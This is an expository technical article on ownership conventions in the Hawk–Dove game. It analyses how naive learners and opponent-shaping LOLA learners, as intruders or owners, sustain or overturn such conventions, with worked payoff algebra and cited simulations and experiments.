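# Forward-looking learners and ownership conventions in the Hawk–Dove game

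## Ownership conventions and why short-sighted learners keep them

The Hawk–Dove game models a contest over a prize that only one side can have whole, such as a territory or a nesting site. Each side either escalates (Hawk) or gives way when the other escalates (Dove), and a fight does more harm than the prize is worth. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the game in 1973 to explain why well-armed animals so rarely fight to the death. In Chicken, which has the same structure, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

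Many animals, and most people, avoid such fights by following an ownership convention in which the owner of a resource plays Hawk and the newcomer plays Dove. Biologists call this the Bourgeois strategy. Under the reversed convention, the intruder plays Hawk and the owner plays Dove. Agents that simply repeat what has worked for them can sustain either convention indefinitely without outside enforcement, as a little algebra shows.

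Machine-learning researchers have built agents that predict how others will learn and choose their own behaviour to influence that learning, a practice known as opponent shaping. The evolutionary argument for the convention does not cover such agents. How they would affect the convention depends on what sustains it among agents without foresight.

### Payoffs without a cue

Write V for the value of the prize and C for the cost of losing a fight. Two Hawks fight, and each is as likely to win V as to suffer C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. A Hawk takes the whole of V from a Dove, who gets nothing, and two Doves share. With V = 2 and C = 4 the payoffs to the player on the left are these:

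| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

A single Hawk among Doves earns 2 while the Doves earn 1, and a single Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −1. If a fraction p of opponents play Hawk, a Hawk earns 2 − 3p and a Dove earns 1 − p, so the two strategies earn the same at p = 1/2, or p = V/C in general. This balance is stable because Hawks earn less than Doves when p is higher and more when it is lower.

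Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the same numbers and points out that everybody earns 0.5 at this balance, half of what they would earn in a population of pure Doves. The balance can arise from individuals who each toss a coin to choose between Hawk and Dove, or from equal numbers of lifelong Hawks and lifelong Doves. Average payoffs are the same in both cases, but Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, showed that in a finite population chance tends to favour the coin-tossers, without guaranteeing that they take over.

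Garrido-Merchán concludes that self-interested agents in training will settle at this ratio, and that only a change in V/C will move them. This is true only while the agents cannot tell their roles apart.

### What the ownership cue adds

Suppose one player in each contest, the owner, arrived first, and both players know it. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, called this kind of difference an uncorrelated asymmetry, meaning that it changes neither the value of the prize nor either player's chance of winning a fight. It only lets players follow a strategy with one action for the owner and another for the intruder.

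If everyone follows the ownership convention, the owner always gets 2 and the intruder 0. An agent that finds itself in each role half the time earns 1 on average, twice what it would earn in the population without a cue. A lone newcomer with some other strategy fares worse:

| Newcomer's strategy | as owner | as intruder | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership convention | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always Hawk | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
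| Always Dove | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reversed convention | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The lone Hawk loses its advantage in the fights it starts as an intruder, and the lone Dove shares prizes it could have kept as an owner. They earn the same here only because C is exactly twice V. In general, the Hawk earns (C − V)/4 less than a follower of the convention and the Dove earns V/4 less, so following the convention beats both whenever C is greater than V.

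Maynard Smith and Parker had an exact test for whether a strategy lasts. Write E(J, I) for the payoff to an agent playing J against an agent playing I. Strategy I is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every alternative J one of two conditions holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that a rare newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that the newcomer ties against residents, but residents do better against newcomers than newcomers do against their own kind.

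Without a cue, choosing between Hawk and Dove by coin toss is evolutionarily stable under the tie-breaking condition. Every strategy earns 0.5 against a coin-tosser, but against a newcomer who plays Hawk with some probability q other than 1/2, the coin-tosser earns 2(q − 1/2)² more than the newcomer would earn against its own kind, which is always positive.

Once the cue is available, the same coin-tossing strategy fails. A follower of the ownership convention earns 0.5 against coin-tossers, just as they do against each other. But followers average 1 against each other, while coin-tossers average 0.5 against followers, so the followers spread. The convention itself meets the first condition, because no newcomer in the table earns close to 1 against it.

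The reversed convention, in which owners always retreat, is also stable. The payoffs don't depend on who came first, so every figure in the table still applies if the labels "owner" and "intruder" are swapped. A population that follows the reversed convention also averages 1, and a lone Hawk or Dove in it also averages 0.5. An agent that respected ownership in this population would fight whenever it was the owner and share whenever it was the intruder, for an average of 0. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that a contest with an uncorrelated asymmetry typically has two stable strategies, one for each way of reading the cue.

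Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real asymmetry is wholly uncorrelated. An owner usually has more to lose, having learned where the food is or built a nest. In that case both rules can still be stable, but they are no longer equally easy to reach. They showed this for a contest of endurance, in which the side willing to wait longer wins. A population that starts out ignoring roles evolves towards the rule that favours the side with more at stake. They called the other rule paradoxical.

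### Learners without foresight

Behaviour can follow payoffs through learning as well as evolution. A naive learner improves its policy (its probabilities of choosing each action) against the other agents' current behaviour, as if they were not learning too. Machine-learning designers often train agents this way because they can then treat the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán remarks that the assumption that the others are not learning is correct when they have stopped changing, but wrong during a training run in which everyone changes at once.

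The standard evolutionary model is the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In Hawk–Dove without a cue, the share p of Hawks grows at the rate p(1 − p)(V − pC)/2. This rate is zero at p = V/C, and p moves back toward that value from either side.

Garrido-Merchán restates a theorem of Börgers and Sarin that agents who make an action more likely in proportion to the payoff it has just brought approach the replicator dynamic, over any fixed stretch of time, as their learning steps shrink towards zero. Softmax policy gradient, a standard rule in machine learning, matches the replicator dynamic less closely. In *The evolutionary dynamics of soft-max policy gradient in multi-agent settings*, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2025) found that it follows the replicator dynamic of a game with transformed payoffs, though with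 only two actions it still moves towards whichever has the higher payoff.

Now give the two roles separate probabilities. Let x be the intruder's probability of playing Hawk and y the owner's. Against such an intruder the owner earns x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)V by playing Hawk and (1 − x)V/2 by playing Dove. Subtracting the second from the first gives the owner's gain from more Hawk:

(V − xC)/2

The intruder faces the same sum with the roles exchanged, so its gain from more Hawk is:

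(V − yC)/2

With V = 2 and C = 4, these are 1 − 2x for the owner and 1 − 2y for the intruder. Each side's incentive to be aggressive therefore depends only on how aggressive the other side is.

Under the ownership convention, the intruder never plays Hawk (x = 0) and the owner always does (y = 1). The owner's incentive to play Hawk is +1 and the intruder's is −1, so both already play the action their incentive favours. If both drift a little, to x = 0.1 and y = 0.9, the incentives become +0.8 and −0.8, and a naive owner moves back towards Hawk and a naive intruder towards Dove. The correction weakens as the drift grows, but it keeps its direction as long as the intruder plays Hawk less than half the time and the owner more than half. Inside that region x can only fall and y can only rise, so two naive learners who enter it never leave. The reversed convention has its own region, with x above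 one half and y below, where small departures from the convention die out in the same way.

Outside these regions, if both players learn at the same speed, the role that starts with the higher probability of playing Hawk ends up with the prize. For example, at x = 0.7 and y = 0.8 the incentives to play Hawk are −0.4 for the owner and −0.6 for the intruder. Both become less aggressive, but the intruder does so faster. Its probability of playing Hawk falls below one half while the owner's is still above it, and play then settles on the convention that the owner keeps the prize.

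The point x = y = 1/2, where both incentives vanish, is still a rest point but is no longer stable. If y rises slightly above 1/2, the intruder begins to yield, which makes Hawk the better choice for the owner, and the gap between x and y widens. This could not happen without the cue, because an agent that doesn't know its role has to use the same probability in both roles.

Learning rules differ in how quickly they correct a departure from the convention. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derived the speed of softmax policy gradient for two actions. For an action with probability x, the speed is proportional to x²(1 − x)², compared with x(1 − x) for the replicator dynamic. At a probability of 0.99, the policy-gradient learner is therefore roughly a hundred times slower, up to a constant. Once settled, it is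 slow to correct a small lapse and just as slow to give up a habit that no longer benefits it.

### How firm the result is

The algebra supports the claim that short-sighted learners keep an ownership convention once they have one. It gives much less reason to think that they will find it, or that they will find it rather than the reverse convention, in which owners yield to intruders.

In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated agents who each visit one other agent per round and learn separate habits for hosting and for visiting. The learning rule is extremely short-sighted. An agent keeps a running score for each action, adds the payoff the action has just brought, lets old scores fade, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its score. When visitors picked their hosts at random and the payoffs treated both roles alike,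 the runs split evenly between the two conventions, as the simple model predicts.

The split disappeared when agents could also learn whom to visit. The reversed convention then became by far the most common outcome across the payoffs that Foley and colleagues tried, and it remained common even where the payoffs moderately favoured ownership. They saw the same pattern in populations of 20 and of 2,000. This happens because only visitors choose their partners. A host who is slightly more likely to play Dove attracts more visitors, and those visitors learn that playing Hawk on a visit brings a good payoff.

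*Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022), an article in *Philosophy of Science*, considers what such results imply for the idea that ownership is a convention. It finds that when little is at stake, behaviour is conventional but ownership norms rarely evolve, and when much is at stake, ownership predominates but is no longer conventional. The incentive formulas suggest how ownership could stop being conventional at high stakes. If the prize is worth more to the owner than a fight costs, the owner gains from playing Hawk whatever the intruder does, so the owner's choice doesn't depend on a convention.

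Learners may also fail to agree on any rule. De Beule (2012), in *Overcoming the Tragedy of the Commune in the Hawk-Dove game*, gave agents much the same learning rule and a signal indicating whether they were first or second. Agents became fixed in different habits before a common one could form, and a shared convention did not always emerge. With favourable settings of the learning rule, one did emerge when new agents steadily replaced old ones, because the newcomers were still exploring and picked up whichever habit was more common. Foley and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by having every agent occasionally act at random. Without these random actions, their populations tended to get stuck in mixed arrangements, in which a few yielding hosts drew crowds of aggressive visitors. Learners seem to need some continuing experimentation to reach a shared convention.

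People behave in yet another way. In *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020), 474 participants, mostly students, played 30 rounds of Hawk–Dove in groups of six, with a new partner drawn from the group each round. The prize was 50 tokens and the fight cost 100, the same ratio as in the running example, and there was a small extra charge when two Doves shared the prize.

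In some groups, one member of each pair held the tokens before the contest, having received them at random or won them in a race to find a hidden code or set sliders on a screen. In other groups nobody held the tokens, and the pair differed only in a colour label, assigned at random or awarded for winning the code race. The instructions never mentioned property or possession.

When possession was the cue, owners played Hawk more often than intruders, and any coordination that emerged followed the ownership convention, never the reverse. Owners who had earned the tokens defended them most. A colour label also worked as a cue when participants had won it. When the labels were random, a clear convention appeared in only one group, although in theory a colour serves as well as any other cue. Participants had only thirty rounds to agree on what an arbitrary label meant, while the simulated learners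 had up to a million.

As Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge, the participants had also spent their lives among people who respect possession, so the experiment cannot show that learning from payoffs led them to the rule. The result fits better with the view that people already follow the rule when they arrive and payoffs then keep them following it. Fabbri and colleagues also cite a survey of 100 papers on animal contests that found the ownership convention in 84 species and the reverse in only one. One explanation they review is that under the reversed convention nobody keeps a resource long enough to benefit from it. The simple model leaves out this effect because it ends when the contest does.

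The stability result is limited because the average payoff of 1 assumes that everyone is an owner half the time. An agent who is always the intruder earns 0 every round under the convention, and Fabbri and colleagues report the objection that such an agent has little reason to keep respecting it. A naive learner in that position respects it anyway, because it considers only the immediate payoff, and defying a determined owner once brings −1 instead of 0.

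### What foresight could change

An intruder that looks further ahead has a reason to defy the owner. The owner's incentive to play Hawk is 1 − 2x, where x is the probability that the intruder plays Hawk, so the intruder can change it. Suppose the intruder plays Hawk three times in four against an owner who always fights. It loses 0.75 per contest on average, when yielding would give it 0, so no naive learner would keep doing this. But the owner's incentive is now −0.5, and if the owner is a naive learner it begins to yield. Once the owner plays Hawk less than half the time, Hawk is the intruder's better move even in the current round, and play eventually settles on the reversed convention, which gives the intruder 2 per contest. Whether defiance is worthwhile depends on how fast the owner learns and how much the intruder cares about later rounds.

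Foresight in the owner could have the opposite effect. An owner who faces a burst of aggression, with x above one half, would do better in the short run to give way. But if it expects the intruder to learn, it may keep fighting, because the intruder's incentive stays negative as long as y is above one half, and the aggression should fade. If both sides reason this way, each may hold out for the other to learn first, and both receive −1 per contest while they do. Two naive learners in the same corner of the game would both have backed away.

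Forward-looking learners might therefore uphold the ownership convention, exploit it for their own benefit, or destabilize it and bring back the fights it prevents. The theory and experiments are meant to establish which of these happens and under what conditions.

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have put a shaper, an agent that does opponent shaping, into a contest with an ownership cue. The available evidence is indirect and comes from Chicken and from Hawk–Dove without the cue. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) compares shapers with naive learners in Chicken. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tests shapers built from language models against learning opponents in repeated games, including Chicken. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simulation of 200,000 learners, includes Hawk–Dove but pairs its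 agents at random and gives them no roles.

Repeated Chicken between the same two players resembles an ownership contest, since the players' identities can serve as the cue for who yields, just as ownership does. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two neural networks to cross a grid on intersecting paths, with a heavy penalty for collisions. One learned to go straight ahead and the other to step aside or wait, depending on which happened to reach its goal first in training. Results from such pairs should carry over fairly directly to an owner and an intruder who never exchange roles. They are a weaker guide to a population whose members switch between the two roles, because an agent that teaches others to yield to intruders will eventually be an owner facing those same agents as intruders.

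## Anticipating one learning step: the LOLA rule between owner and intruder

To tell whether challenging a determined owner is worthwhile, an intruder has to predict how its own behaviour will change the owner's. The simplest prediction covers a single learning step. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) built such a prediction into a learning rule, LOLA, which much later work on opponent shaping tries to repair or replace.

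### From a naive step to a LOLA step

Suppose that each player's policy depends on one adjustable number, its parameter. (Real policies usually have many, but the rule works the same way.) Write θ₁ for the shaper's parameter and θ₂ for the opponent's, and R₁ and R₂ for their expected payoffs. Each payoff depends on both parameters. A naive learner holds θ₂ fixed, works out the slope of its own payoff as θ₁ changes, and moves a little way uphill:

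θ₁ → θ₁ + δ · ∂R₁/∂θ₁

The slope ∂R₁/∂θ₁ is the naive gradient, and δ sets the size of the step.

A LOLA learner supposes that the opponent is a naive learner, about to take a step of its own:

Δθ₂ = η · ∂R₂/∂θ₂

The look-ahead rate η is the step size the shaper assumes its opponent uses. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) points out that η may differ from the opponent's real learning rate. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) treats η as a parameter set by whoever deploys the learner. Setting η to zero recovers the naive learner, and setting it far above the opponent's real rate amounts to looking several steps ahead.

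The LOLA learner then tries to improve the payoff it will have after the opponent's step, R₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the step is small, that payoff is roughly

R₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂R₁/∂θ₂

which is the present payoff plus the size of the opponent's step times what each unit of it is worth to the shaper.

The opponent's step depends on θ₁, because the direction in which the opponent wants to move depends on what the shaper is doing. A shaper that takes this into account has to differentiate through the step as well, and its gradient then has three parts:

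- the naive term, ∂R₁/∂θ₁;
- the anticipating term, Δθ₂ · ∂²R₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂;
- the shaping term, (∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁) · ∂R₁/∂θ₂, in which ∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁ = η · ∂²R₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

Under the anticipating term, a learner takes the opponent's move as given and adjusts to it, as a driver in Chicken holds course after seeing the other car begin to swerve. The shaping term instead leads the learner to try to change that move, for example by speeding up to make the other driver swerve.

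Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipating term because they wanted to study how a learner steers its opponent, and they left the term's effect to future work. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) put it back in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. They also noted that Zhang and Lesser had used a rule with the anticipating term but no shaping term in 2010, before LOLA. Whether LOLA includes the anticipating term determines whether a peaceful intruder ever starts to challenge.

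Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, derive the shaping term for any feature of the opponent that changes smoothly and predictably, such as its beliefs about who the shaper is. In LOLA, that feature is the opponent's parameters. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) connects the term to the economists' model of a leader who moves first and a follower who responds. If the shaper assumes that the opponent takes a Newton step instead of a small step, LOLA with the shaping term becomes the leader's learning rule. A Newton step uses the curvature of the opponent's payoff to move directly toward the opponent's best reply.

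### The founding result

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The learners remembered only the previous round, so a policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

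Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the payoff from constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of playing tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, at 81% for LOLA learners and 20.8% for naive ones. When the learners had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, the probability for LOLA learners fell to 66.4%.

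LOLA learners developed reciprocity through learning, whereas designers had written it into earlier programs. They did so because a player that cooperates conditionally gives a learning opponent a reason to cooperate, and the shaping term rewards the player for this influence. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, includes this rediscovery of a classic strategy.

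LOLA's success in finding tit-for-tat is less robust than it first seemed. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) expressed the same five-probability policies with different parameters, and LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat, even though the set of possible policies was unchanged. With neural networks, LOLA often learned to defect unconditionally. Two networks that behaved identically but had different weights could behave quite differently after a single LOLA update.

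Foerster and colleagues also paired a LOLA learner with a naive one in the prisoner's dilemma. The LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, both better than the −1.99 that naive learners got when paired with each other. In that game a LOLA learner can offer its opponent a better payoff, but an intruder trying to overturn an ownership convention can only threaten, because the owner loses whatever the intruder gains by the switch.

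Hutter gives an example of shaping by threat. A proposer divides $10 either fairly, with $5 each, or unfairly, with $8 for itself and $2 for a responder, who may refuse an unfair split and leave both with nothing. A naive responder always learns to accept, since $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder with η = 1 learns, from some starting points, to refuse more often, because refusals push the proposer towards fair offers. Similarly, an intruder that fights a stubborn owner accepts a loss now to push the owner towards yielding later.

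### The intruder's calculation

The calculation below applies the published rule to the running example, with V = 2 and C = 4. Its figures do not come from any of the papers cited.

As before, let x be the intruder's probability of playing Hawk and y the owner's. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities and simplifying gives each side's expected payoff:

intruder: 1 + x − y − 2xy

owner: 1 + y − x − 2xy

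The intruder's payoff rises by 1 − 2y for each unit of x, the incentive found earlier, and falls by 1 + 2x for each unit of y. The owner's incentive to play Hawk is 1 − 2x, so each unit of x lowers it by 2.

That last number is why shaping can work in Hawk–Dove without memory: each side's incentive depends on the other's behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma between players without memory, defecting gives each player 1 more than cooperating whatever the other does, so neither can change the other's incentive and the shaping term is zero.

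Learning programs usually adjust a parameter that can take any value, rather than the probability itself, because a step could take a probability below 0 or above 1. A sigmoid function then converts the parameter to a probability, x = 1/(1 + e^−a) for the intruder and y = 1/(1 + e^−b) for the owner. A small change in a changes x by x(1 − x) times as much, and a small change in b changes y by y(1 − y) times as much. This factor is 0.25 for a player that plays Hawk half the time, 0.09 at 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%.

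The intruder predicts that the owner's parameter will move by

Δb = η(1 − 2x) · y(1 − y)

Each term in the intruder's gradient contains the factor x(1 − x). It is always positive, so it affects the speed of learning but not the direction, and the terms are easier to read without it:

| Term | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 − 2y | what more Hawk earns against the present owner |
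| Anticipating | −2η(1 − 2x)[y(1 − y)]² | Hawk earns less if the owner is about to fight more |
| Shaping | +2η(1 + 2x)[y(1 − y)]² | more Hawk now makes the owner fight less after its step |

The shaping term is positive because it multiplies two negative effects. The intruder's aggression weakens the owner's incentive to fight, and the owner's fighting hurts the intruder. The factor y(1 − y) appears twice because it limits both how far the owner's parameter moves and how much that movement changes the owner's behaviour.

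Under the original rule, which keeps the naive and shaping terms, the intruder's push toward Hawk has the sign of

(1 − 2y) + 2η(1 + 2x)[y(1 − y)]²

With the anticipating term restored, the brackets (1 + 2x) and (1 − 2x) partly cancel, leaving 4x, and the sign is that of

(1 − 2y) + 8ηx[y(1 − y)]²

Now take an intruder that almost never fights, so that x is close to 0, and an owner that fights more than half the time. A naive intruder would stay peaceful. Under the original rule, the intruder starts to challenge once η exceeds (2y − 1)/(2[y(1 − y)]²):

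| Owner plays Hawk | Intruder's naive push | Look-ahead rate at which it starts to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| 70% | −0.4 | 4.5 |
| 80% | −0.6 | 12 |
| 90% | −0.8 | 49 |
| 99% | −0.98 | 5,000 |

The threshold rises about 28-fold as the owner goes from fighting 60% of the time to 90%. A factor of four comes from the intruder's larger immediate payoff loss when it challenges, and the other factor of seven arises because the owner responds less to the intruder. Suppose η is 1 and the intruder goes from never fighting to fighting one contest in ten. That lowers the owner's predicted probability of playing Hawk after its next step by about 1.2 percentage points if the owner now fights 60% of the time, but by only 0.16 points if it fights 90% of the time.

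These thresholds depend on the payoff units. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the naive term by ten and the shaping term by a hundred, so the thresholds fall to a tenth. Hutter chose payoffs in the tens for this reason, and notes that adding up payoffs over a repeated game has a similar effect. With the discount Foerster and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game is worth 25 rounds, which would lower the threshold at 90% from 49 to about 2 and the one at 99% to 200. The steep rise from row to row stays the same.

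For comparison, Hutter tried look-ahead rates from 0.1 to 100. Willi and colleagues used rates between 0.01 and 10 in most of their games and found that low rates made little difference to behaviour. At low rates, all the learners they tested defected in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and settled on the unfair split in Hutter's bargaining game.

### A quiet intruder and a contested prize

Restoring the anticipating term removes the thresholds in the table. At x = 0 the second part of the formula is zero, so no look-ahead rate is high enough to make the intruder challenge. An owner that nobody challenges is about to become more aggressive, and the expected loss from meeting that aggression, which the original rule leaves out, exactly cancels the expected gain from discouraging it.

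Both versions also rely on the owner's step being small, which is a poor assumption at the high rates in the table. At η = 49, the predicted step takes an unchallenged owner from 90% Hawk to about 99.9%. Hutter avoids the approximation by differentiating the payoff after the full step. Done that way for the owner and intruder, the push toward Hawk is positive only if

sinh(b + (1 − 2x)k) < (1 + 2x)k, where k = ηy(1 − y)

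Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which is larger than the number itself for any positive number. When x is 0 and the owner fights more than half the time, b is positive and the condition becomes sinh(b + k) < k, which is impossible. The exact calculation therefore agrees with the restored rule that a wholly peaceful intruder stays peaceful.

An intruder that already fights fairly often can increase its Hawk play even against an owner that often fights. By the exact condition, an intruder that plays Hawk 20% of the time will do this, at some look-ahead rate, against any owner that fights less than about 64% of the time. If the intruder plays Hawk 40% of the time, the threshold rises to about 87%.

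Two starting points, both with η = 3, show how this affects a convention. In the first, the owner fights 60% of the time and the intruder 40%, so the ownership convention has barely begun to form. Two naive learners would complete it. A LOLA intruder, however, is pushed toward Hawk in all three versions of the calculation. The push is +0.42 under the original rule, +0.35 with the anticipating term restored and +0.33 with the exact gradient. If both sides learn in small steps at the same speed, the intruder under the original rule comes to fight more than 50% of the time while the owner still fights about 63% of the time. From then on a naive owner does better by yielding, and play moves to the reversed convention.

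In the second case the owner again fights 60% of the time, but the intruder fights only 10% of the time. The naive term is −0.20, the anticipating term −0.28 and the shaping term +0.41. The restored rule gives the intruder a slightly negative push, while the original rule gives it a push of about +0.21. Even under the original rule, the challenge soon fails. The owner's parameter moves about ten times as fast as the intruder's, because the owner's probability of fighting is close to 50% and the intruder is close to pure Dove. By the time the owner fights about 67% of the time, the intruder's push has turned negative.

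One-step shaping can overturn an ownership convention that is still forming, but it has almost no effect on a settled one. This is because the shaper accounts only for the owner's behavior after one learning step, and an owner whose policy is nearly fixed will barely change in that step.

### The owner's calculation

The roles are symmetrical, so swapping x and y gives the owner's push toward Hawk under the original rule:

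(1 − 2x) + 2η(1 + 2y)[x(1 − x)]²

The shaping term is positive here too. In an intruder it works against the naive term, but in an owner whose intruders mostly yield, both terms favour fighting. The table shows the push for an owner that plays Hawk 90% of the time and uses a look-ahead rate of 1:

| Intruder plays Hawk | Naive owner's push | LOLA owner's push |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | +0.80 | +0.85 |
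| 30% | +0.40 | +0.65 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.35 |
| 60% | −0.20 | +0.12 |
| 70% | −0.40 | −0.15 |

Such an owner never gives way sooner than a naive one, whatever its look-ahead rate. When the intruder fights 60% of the time, a naive owner starts to retreat, but the LOLA owner holds on because it predicts that its resistance will discourage the intruder. Restoring the anticipating term further strengthens the push to fight for any owner that fights more than half the time, since this owner also predicts that the intruder will back off. The shaping term adds almost nothing against an intruder that hardly ever fights, because that intruder can't become much less aggressive.

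### How much depends on the way the owner learns

The owner's learning rule helps protect a settled convention. The sigmoid learner above works much like softmax policy gradient, which is slow to move away from an action it has settled on. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) tested softmax policy gradient on matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner was slow to switch, and adding a third, useless action made it much slower.

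Hennes and colleagues removed the extra probability factor that causes the delay, which brings the rule back to the replicator dynamic. An owner that learned this way would move its parameter by η(1 − 2x), without the factor y(1 − y). The intruder's shaping term would then contain only one such factor, and the thresholds under the original rule would fall from 49 to 4.4 for an owner at 90% and from 5,000 to 49 for an owner at 99%. If the owner adjusted its probability directly, no such factor would remain, and the thresholds would be 0.40 and 0.49. Removing the factor therefore makes an owner both quicker to adapt to changed circumstances and easier to shape.

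Zhao and colleagues criticise LOLA for this sensitivity to parameters, which means that the figures in the intruder's table hold only for sigmoid policies. The finding about peaceful intruders does not depend on sigmoid policies. With the full gradient, an intruder at x = 0 never starts to challenge an owner that fights more than half the time, whichever of these three ways the owner learns.

### What the calculation takes for granted

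The intruder in this calculation knows the owner's payoffs, current policy and learning rule. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* notes that LOLA's gradient-based successors still need this kind of information each time they update. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA learners that estimated the opponent's policy from its past actions, in a game where two players collect coins and each loses points when the other takes coins of its colour. LOLA learners with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that had to estimate the parameters took it about 60% of the time. Estimating the owner's policy would be easier in an ownership contest, because an observer can count how often the owner fights. It is harder to observe how much the owner will change its policy after its next loss.

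The calculation also assumes that the same two players keep meeting in the same roles. If an intruder fights one owner and then moves on, it bears the whole loss from the fight, but the next intruder to challenge that owner benefits from what the owner learned.

Neither player remembers past moves, so the intruder can only fight more or less often. With memory, it could make its threat conditional, for example by fighting only after the owner has fought, much as tit-for-tat makes cooperation conditional. The intruder also anticipates only the owner's next learning step. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* lists this short lookahead among LOLA's main limitations. It matters here because a settled owner might give way after many small steps, none of which is worth a fight by itself.

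The intruder tries to shape an owner that is a naive learner. If the owner also uses LOLA, each side predicts that the other will give way, and both predictions can be wrong.

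## What happens when both sides anticipate each other

Suppose that the owner and the intruder both play Hawk 60% of the time. This is more fighting than is good for either of them, so two naive learners would back away, each with a push toward Hawk of −0.2. If both instead use the original LOLA rule with a look-ahead rate of 3, each predicts that the other is about to cut its Hawk play from 60% to about 56.5%, and that a little extra aggression of its own would make that cut larger. The push changes from −0.2 to +0.56 on both sides, so both fight more, even though each predicted that the other would fight less.

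Each LOLA learner mistakenly models its opponent as a naive learner, which would yield in this position, but another LOLA learner does not yield. Restoring the anticipating term makes the problem slightly worse, raising the push to +0.63, because each side then also plans to profit from the other's retreat, which doesn't happen.

Letcher and colleagues pointed out a second mistake in LOLA, which concerns timing. Both players update at the same time, so the opponent's next step depends on the shaper's old policy. LOLA differentiates through that step as if it depended on the new policy, which can only influence the opponent one step later.

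### Two riders on a tandem

In 2018 Letcher and colleagues devised a game that shows the damage with very little algebra. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push on the pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle runs smoothly when the forces cancel out, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their payoffs are:

rider A: −(x + y)² + 2x

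rider B: −(x + y)² + 2y

Write s for the sum x + y. A naive rider's payoff rises by 2 − 2s for each extra unit of force, so two naive riders come to rest at s = 1, where their payoffs add up to zero. The LOLA gradient, with all three terms, is the same for both riders:

- the naive term, 2 − 2s;
- the anticipating term, −4η(1 − s);
- the shaping term, +4ηs.

At s = 1 the first two terms vanish and the shaping term does not. Each rider therefore pushes harder, expecting the other to ease off and restore the balance. They stop only when the three terms cancel, at

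s = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η)

With η = 0.1, this gives a sum of s = 4/3, and each rider earns 4/9 less than if both had been naive. With η = 0.2, s rises to 3 and each rider earns 6 less than if both had been naive. When η is 1/4 or more, the riders never settle and keep pedalling harder against each other.

Letcher and colleagues did 300 training runs at η = 0.1, and the average loss was 4/9, as the algebra predicts. They called the behaviour arrogant. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) still lists failure to stay at stable rest points among LOLA's limitations.

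The small-step approximation does not cause this behavior. Hutter solved the same game with the exact gradient. With that gradient, the riders stop at s = 1.31 instead of 1.33 when η = 0.1, and the rate at which they run out of control rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

### Resting where neither side plays a best reply

At s = 4/3, either rider could gain at once by easing off. In evolutionary models that use the replicator dynamic, a population rests only where all the strategies in use earn the same, and if an unused strategy would earn more, a few newcomers using it would spread. Every stable rest point is therefore a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy. Two LOLA learners can instead come to rest where the payoff each gives up now exactly balances the gain it expects from influencing the other, even if it has no such influence.

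The same thing happens in Hawk–Dove. The following figures come from applying the original LOLA rule to the running example, with V = 2 and C = 4. Suppose first that there is no ownership cue, and that a single policy learns in self-play. It settles at these levels:

| Look-ahead rate | Hawk play at rest | Average payoff | Payoff from switching to Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
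| 1 | 62% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 76% | −0.14 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 87% | −0.50 | 0.13 |

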